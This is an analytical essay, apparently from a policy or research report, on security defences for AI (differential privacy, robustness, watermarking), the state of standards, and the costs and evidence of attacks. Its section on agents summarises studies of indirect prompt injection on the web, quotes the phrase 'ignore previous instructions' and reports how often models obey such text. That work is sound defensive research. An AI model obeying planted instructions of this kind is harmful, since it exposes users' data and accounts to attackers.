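In 2024 the UK government published two reviews it had commissioned. One of them, *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues), screened about 18,000 publications and analysed 415, of which 323 were academic papers. Hardly any of the academic papers contained specific recommendations for developers. Most existing standards covered the design of AI systems, and few covered building, deploying or monitoring them.

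The team also found no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic defences, although Google was already using differential privacy for its keyboard. The team relied on public sources and leading research venues, and acknowledged that these may not reflect what companies use.

*Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) collected 45 recommendations from 67 publications. Garraghan complained that the recommendations covered what developers should do much more often than how to do it. Many of the major frameworks also cited one another, so advice that seemed to have wide support could come from very few original sources. He found 23 reported attacks on AI systems in commercial use, fewer than 30% of which were real incidents rather than demonstrations. He found only two cases in which anyone had examined whether a remedy worked on the live system. Garraghan runs an AI security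 company, so he has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but Martinez del Rincon and colleagues reached similar conclusions.

The advice could be vague. His entry on watermarking describes adding hidden patterns to the training data, which is a way to plant an ownership watermark, but gives the typical use as tracing AI-generated content, which requires an output watermark. An engineer could not tell which of the two to build.

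### What the main documents now ask for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences is the broadest guidance. Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences against altered inputs. They recommend differential privacy against leaks of training data and suggest output watermarks to limit misuse. They mention query limits as a defence against model theft, but not ownership watermarks. They advise developers to test robustness with adaptive attacks, and to audit private models by planting canary records in the training data. They set no required level of protection, because they think acceptable risk depends on how an organisation uses the model.

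NIST gives more detailed advice on differential privacy. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST, 2025), released in final form in March 2025 with sample code, cover private machine learning as well as statistics. In the December 2023 draft, NIST wrote that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but that many deployments use values up to 20. An observer's odds that a record was in the data can shift by a factor of 485 million at ε = 20, compared with 2.7 at ε = 1. Vassilev and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release.

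A company could easily get around a limit on ε alone by choosing a larger δ. In the draft's example, a guarantee of ρ = 0.1 in zCDP, the measure Google uses for its keyboard, converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The protection is identical, but only the first figure would meet a limit of 2. NIST therefore recommended reporting the original numbers and using the same δ when comparing systems, with 10⁻⁵ as a reasonable choice in most cases.

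The draft describes the privacy unit as more important than ε in many ways, and advises practitioners to first consider protecting everything a person contributes. NIST called the draft a first step towards a standard that would prescribe settings and make it possible to certify systems. The final version did not settle the matter, and when NIST released it, co-author Gary Howarth said there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

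The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two documents on neural network robustness under the number 24029. The first, from 2021, gives an overview of ways to assess robustness. The second, from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which prove that a network has a stated property. It does not specify which property to prove or how large a change the network must withstand.

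The UK government published its code of practice for AI security in January 2025. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises the code's second principle as saying that developers should design systems to withstand adversarial attacks. The principle doesn't specify a method, so a developer could respond with adversarial training, a filter on inputs or a rule that a person reviews every decision. It also doesn't define a success rate that would count as withstanding an attack. According to National Law Review's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* (2025), the code is voluntary and the accompanying guide gives examples of how to comply.

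ETSI, a European standards organisation, then developed the code into a technical specification. It has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. In January 2026, ETSI announced a full European standard that builds on the specification. ETSI (2026) describes the standard as baseline requirements for the whole life of an AI system.

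Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must address several listed threats where appropriate, including poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not name any of the four defences or set a numerical target.

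European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail through harmonised standards. A company that follows one can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The standards are behind schedule. When Martinez del Rincon and colleagues listed the European work in early 2024, the item on technical solutions to AI-specific vulnerabilities was still at a preliminary stage. Until the standards are ready, each company must decide for itself what "appropriate" means and be prepared to defend its decision.

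In the United States, companies that signed the White House accord on AI are waiting for minimum standards for their internal controls. The standards are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will mention any of the four defences.

The table combines the most specific advice from NIST, ISO and IEC, and the EU's code on marking AI-generated content.

| Defence | Measurable target | Advice on testing |
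|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Attack the model with knowledge of its defence |
| Certified robustness | None | Prove a chosen property with formal methods |
| Differential privacy | None required; a draft calls ε ≤ 1 strong | Plant records and look for traces of them |
| Ownership watermark | None | None |
| Output watermark | No limit on error rates | Use the provider's own tests until recognised benchmarks exist |

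Engineers therefore have much more guidance than in 2024, and better advice on testing, but they still have to choose nearly every numerical value themselves.

### Does missing guidance prevent deployment?

Many practitioners say they want guidance. Guidance alone would lead them to use the defences only if they are willing to accept the extra computation and lost accuracy, and are holding back mainly because they don't know which method or setting to choose.

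The best evidence for this view comes from differential privacy (DP). NIST believes a lack of standards makes the technology harder to adopt. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, reports that useful techniques are scattered among papers or known only to practitioners. It also reports that losses of accuracy, "both real and perceived", discourage people from using DP. Guidance can correct mistaken beliefs about accuracy. It can also reduce some of the real loss, since McKenna and colleagues blamed wasteful settings on a lack of clear instructions.

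The defences with the most guidance are not the ones companies use most. Differential privacy has had a long practical guide since 2023 and official guidelines since 2025, yet the language models trained with it are still mostly research releases. Formal verification has had an international standard since 2023 but is hardly used outside research. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to resist injected instructions without a standard for how to do it.

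Garraghan's review cites 11 publications that recommend hardening models through adversarial training and related methods, five that recommend differential privacy and three that recommend watermarking. By late 2026, output watermarks were the most widely deployed of these defences. The numbers are small, and the watermarking entry combines two techniques, but they don't suggest that defences recommended more often are used more.

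The timing is also evidence against the claim. Google put differential privacy into its keyboard almost two years before NIST drafted its guidelines. Google's instructions for its text watermark were available from 2024, but its competitors mostly waited for European law before marking their own text. Knowing how to watermark text had not been enough to make them do it. The marking code may have helped them comply, since it appeared at about the same time as the legal duty.

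Vassilev and colleagues point out that formal verification is well established in aviation and cryptography, but that its very high cost has limited its use there too. Companies in those fields use it mainly where regulations require it.

Most of this evidence comes from a few very large companies, whose researchers can work out the settings themselves. Smaller firms may depend much more on published advice, and the UK government wrote a guide to its code with them particularly in mind. The evidence suggests that guidance rarely gives companies a reason to use a defence, though it makes the defence cheaper and safer to use for those that already have a reason.

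### Are the techniques good enough to standardise?

Standards could also be missing because the techniques are too weak. Vassilev and colleagues describe the design of defences as inherently ad hoc and fallible, because researchers lack provably secure learning algorithms for many tasks. They cite Carlini and Wagner, who got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They also expect adversarial training to become prohibitively expensive for models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and sound, because the number of combinations to defend keeps growing.

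Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. No such model could meet a standard that demanded zero successful attacks. A standard would instead have to specify how much effort an attacker may spend, which researchers have only begun to measure.

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues cite an assessment of the AI Act that found a gap between the protection the Act requires and the countermeasures available. If that assessment is right, the people writing harmonised standards have little established practice on robustness to codify.

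Weak techniques only partly explain the lack of standards and required values. ISO and IEC have a document on formal methods even though those methods work only on fairly small networks, so immaturity does not always prevent a standard. Differential privacy, if coded correctly, gives a guarantee that no future attack can break, yet NIST still gives no required ε, because the right value depends on how sensitive the data is and how much accuracy an organisation can give up. Somebody has to choose that value, though more research can inform the choice.

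Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, observe that the few published values of ε are becoming "de facto benchmarks" for new systems. They want NIST to host a public registry of deployments, building on one that already has more than 30 entries. They hope that it will establish norms for particular uses and that comparison will push companies towards stronger protection. But a registry could also weaken protection, because an engineer who finds several respected organisations using an ε near 10 could cite them to justify the same value, even for more sensitive data.

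### The danger of fixing a weak method

Official advice can continue to recommend a defence after researchers have shown its weaknesses. Garraghan lists distillation, which trains a second model on the softened outputs of the first to make it less sensitive to small changes, among the recommendations. He cites four publications for it, but also a 2016 paper that exposed its weaknesses. He also gives gradient masking, which hides the gradient that an attacker would follow, as an example of hardening. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers defeated several such defences by approximating the gradient. If a binding standard had required either method, companies might have had to keep paying for it after researchers had broken it.

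A standard that prescribes a particular test can be just as harmful as one that prescribes a particular defence. Wong and colleagues' image classifier would have passed a standard that specified only a single-step attack, but it failed completely against a multi-step attack. Such a standard would also have given developers an incentive to train specifically against the official test.

The UK code specifies an outcome and leaves the method open, so two companies can both claim to comply while providing very different levels of protection, and a customer cannot compare them. A middle course would standardise what companies must report. For differential privacy, they would report ε, δ and the privacy unit together. For robustness, they would report the permitted changes, the attacks tried and the attacker's budget, and would have to include attacks designed for that particular defence.

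The test should also use the version of the model that customers receive. Companies often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can make it less robust. They also describe adversarial testing as difficult and time-consuming, so a rule requiring it would burden companies more than one that named a method. Small companies would probably have to pay an outside specialist, and regulators would need staff who could judge whether the specialist had really tried to break the model.

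## Whether the threat justifies the cost

A company with the tools and guidance to deploy a defence can still decide that the attacks it would stop are too rare to matter. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies are right to reason this way about robust models, such as adversarially trained ones. Their revised version, published at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, uses the same cost model and makes clearer that the conclusions apply to the average company.

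People who doubt that the threat justifies these defenses give four reasons. First, very few documented malicious attacks on working systems needed adversarial machine learning. Second, an attacker can usually get the same result more easily by other means. Third, ordinary controls, such as identity checks, hand-written rules and human review, cost less than a robust model. Fourth, a robust model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which affects customers every day, even if nobody attacks.

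This argument applies to only some of the four defences. Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy against leaks of training data, and describe it as easy to add and successful in industry. But most of their examples, including the US Census Bureau and LinkedIn, involve publishing or collecting statistics, which is much easier to do privately than training a language model. European law requires output watermarks however small the expected loss.

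### How many attacks pay for one point of accuracy

The cost model compares an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust model of accuracy A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. The ordinary model gets every attacked input wrong, while the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when:

A × p = z

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a defense that lowers accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points will cause more errors than it prevents.

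Mistakes rarely all cost the same, though. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs c, a successful attack costs k, and the robust model withstands a share R of attacks. The break-even point is then:

p × k × R = (1 − p) × c × z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on everything else.

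In this illustrative example, a company makes a million automated decisions a month with a model that is 95% accurate, and each ordinary mistake costs it $10. Losing one point of accuracy adds about 10,000 mistakes, or $100,000 a month. The table shows how many attacks a month the company would have to face for the robust model to pay for itself, excluding training costs.

| Cost of a successful attack | Attacks needed if the robust model withstands 94% | Attacks needed if it withstands 50% |
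|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10,500 | 19,600 |
| $100 | 1,060 | 2,000 |
| $1,000 | 106 | 200 |
| $100,000 | 1.1 | 2 |

If a successful attack costs $10, more than 1% of all decisions would have to be attacks to justify a defense, which is hard to imagine for most businesses, but one or two attacks a month are enough if each costs $100,000. The cost of a successful attack therefore matters at least as much as how often attacks happen.

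Assuming a one-point loss of accuracy is also optimistic. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were on average 7.6 points less accurate than comparable ordinary ones. At $1,000 per attack, and with a model that withstands half of attacks, a loss that large raises the break-even point from 200 attacks a month to about 1,500.

Robust training also requires more computation, but Raff and colleagues probably exaggerate how much. They say it can easily take 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation, and cite Mądry and colleagues. Training against the seven-step attack in that work takes about eight times the usual computation for a network of the same size. A robust model needs a bigger network, but that is unlikely to account for the rest of the claimed increase.

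### How often attacks happen

The best survey evidence comes from the 139 practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues questioned in 2022. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said they had seen someone get around an AI system at work. When asked for details, only five (3.6% of the whole sample) described attacks on the machine learning itself:

- Three described manipulated inputs. One was about job seekers gaming a recruitment system. The other two were about image recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
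- Two described tampering with training data. In one case, workers who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

Of the other 19, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine were too vague to classify. None of the five clearly involved the small, calculated changes that adversarial training defends against.

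This supports the claim that attacks are rare, but it doesn't give a value for p, because the survey counted people who had ever noticed an incident, not attacks per decision. Grosse and colleagues also warn that they may have underestimated how common attacks are, since up to 35 of the participants were academics with no industry experience. People can also only report attacks they notice, and none of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks.

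Public incident records don't provide an attack rate. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, but these include every kind of harm from AI, not just attacks.

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared experts' rankings of security risks with 6,639 labelled records about AI systems. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came about 12th in the records, with a plausible range from 4th to 18th. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies actively defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and become public. The type of record probably matters too, because about 95% came from databases of software flaws, which list weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. An attack that tricks one company's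 chatbot may never appear there.

Many companies also make flaws hard to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI problems in their policies. Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and vendors excluded them in eight of those cases.

A lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, though it doesn't suggest that they are common. A bank that loses $100,000 will usually notice the loss, even if it never learns how the attacker fooled its model, so uncounted attacks are more likely to be ones that cause small losses. Leaks of training data are an exception because they can do serious harm without leaving an obvious trace.

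Raff and colleagues suggest that companies estimate p by having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. If *n* checks turn up no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/*n*. In the illustrative company, about 300 clean checks would show that attacks costing $10 each are too rare to justify a robust model. It would take about 28,000 checks for $1,000 attacks, and almost three million, or nearly three months of decisions, for $100,000 attacks. Random checks therefore work well only when each attack would cost the company little.

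### Easier routes and ordinary controls

In Raff and colleagues' best example of an easier route, an attacker who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could probably alter the patient's record instead. Likewise, a virus writer can evade antivirus software with standard tools for disguising code. Raff and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

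That figure is not very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying, because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, attacks often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Limiting queries, one of the cheapest controls, would make such an attack slower or more expensive, but it would do little against an attacker who practises on a copy of the model.

To test their argument, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had described as real-world or practical attacks. Several were demonstrations by researchers. The most expensive was a fraud against the Chinese tax system, in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues say that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face recogniser.

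They thought a robust model was one of the only good options in just one case, an antivirus product called Cylance. Attackers could take the software apart at home, find the text that it treated as a sign of a safe file, and paste that text into malicious files. In another case, a facial recognition company had exposed its code and training data online. For that company, they recommended robust methods as a second line of defence.

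These are reasonable judgments, but nobody measured what the alternative controls would have cost or how many attacks they would have stopped. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that such controls create friction for users and extra work for staff. They also relied on their own judgment to rate the likelihood of each kind of attack.

They exempt three groups from their advice: governments and their suppliers, organisations, such as banks, where a successful attack pays well, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also think every company should include robustness in its long-term plans, because attackers will target models once other security improves. The third group includes the big developers of language models, which is consistent with the argument that OpenAI and Anthropic train their models against attacks while most of the interviewed companies did not.

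### Agents that read untrusted content

Prompt injection needs no knowledge of machine learning, since the attacker only has to write an instruction where an agent will read it. Two studies have looked for such instructions on the public web.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and excluded harmless matches, such as articles about prompt injection. It found 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had added about 80% of these instructions to their own sites. Across the full dataset, which included two smaller sources, common aims were protecting content and detecting bots.

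In tests of 13 models on pages with injected instructions, the models obeyed at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when they received it with its structure intact. At those rates, and given the number of injections found by searching for known phrases, an agent that opened a million random pages would obey fewer than one injected instruction on average. The true number of injections is higher, because the search misses new wording.

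Google scanned the same public archive of web pages and found mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few instructions tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan left out most social media. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

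However, random web pages are a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads email, because an attacker can choose a target and send the instruction straight to the inbox at almost no cost. Some of the controls that Raff and colleagues recommend, such as asking for a credit card or checking a customer's identity, don't help here because they screen the person who uses the model. In a prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker never needs an account. A company can still limit what the agent can do, or have the user approve each important action, but this makes the agent less useful every day, which is the same objection Raff and colleagues raise against robust models.

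A successful attack does more damage when an agent can send money or files. There were few refusals of permitted requests in Anthropic's coding test, which suggests that safety training no longer has to make a model much less useful in everyday work. The case against robust models is therefore weak for agents with access to private data or accounts, even though there is little public evidence of serious damage so far. The expense will recur because, as Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, this is not a problem that a company solves once.

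### Filtering out personal data

A company worried about leaks can remove personal details from its training data instead of using differential privacy. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that can run on a laptop and masks eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. National Law Review's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) points out that many privacy problems start when people upload raw documents. Unlike differential privacy, the filter can help with this by masking details before a prompt reaches a chatbot.

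On the main benchmark, OpenAI Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal data, and 94% of what it masked was personal. Results were worse on harder text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), reports that on short examples the filter caught 92% of phone numbers when the sentence introduced them as phone numbers, but only 32% when the number stood alone. They say the filter should not serve as a guarantee of anonymity or legal compliance.

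*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) independently evaluates the filter on 32 benchmarks. The filter found 82% of the personal data in invented medical consultations and 49% in English financial documents. In the consultations, only 32% of what it masked counted as personal, partly because the dataset labels only the details of the person asking the question. De Bourcy and colleagues found that training the filter further on a tenth of a dataset of medical and legal questions nearly eliminated its errors on that dataset.

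The evidence on non-Latin alphabets conflicts. Uppala found that the filter recognised almost no names in Persian and Ukrainian, but this was in general text, where it also did badly in languages that use the Latin alphabet. In OpenAI's tests on invented private data, the filter found 86% of the personal data in Arabic and 89% in Russian. A company that handles text in non-Latin alphabets would have to test the filter on its own documents.

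If a hospital's records contain a million personal details, a filter that masks 98% of them leaves 20,000 in the training data, and one that masks 82% leaves 180,000. The model could memorise any of these. The rest of the record stays unmasked, so a rare disease combined with an unusual job may still identify a patient. Membership inference also remains possible, because the hospital still trains on the record.

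Differential privacy covers the parts of a record that a filter would miss, but it gives weak protection to details that appear in many records. A filter can remove every copy of a repeated detail, such as a phone number, if it recognises the format. A hospital therefore has good reason to use both.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor like the one Google uses in its new keyboard system. Data in the computer's memory stays encrypted outside that area. Before sending anything, a customer can request a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the running program.

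Confidential computing protects prompts, training records and a model's weights from the cloud company's staff and from other customers on the same machine. It can prevent a thief from copying the weights from a rented server, which an ownership watermark could at best detect afterwards. It does not prevent a thief from using ordinary queries to build an imitation of the model.

Training and running a model in a sealed environment does not change what the model learns or how it responds. The model can still memorise a patient's record and repeat it to anyone allowed to query it. An altered image or an injected instruction works as well as it would on an ordinary server, because the hardware runs the same model on the same input. The protection is also limited by the security of the processor.
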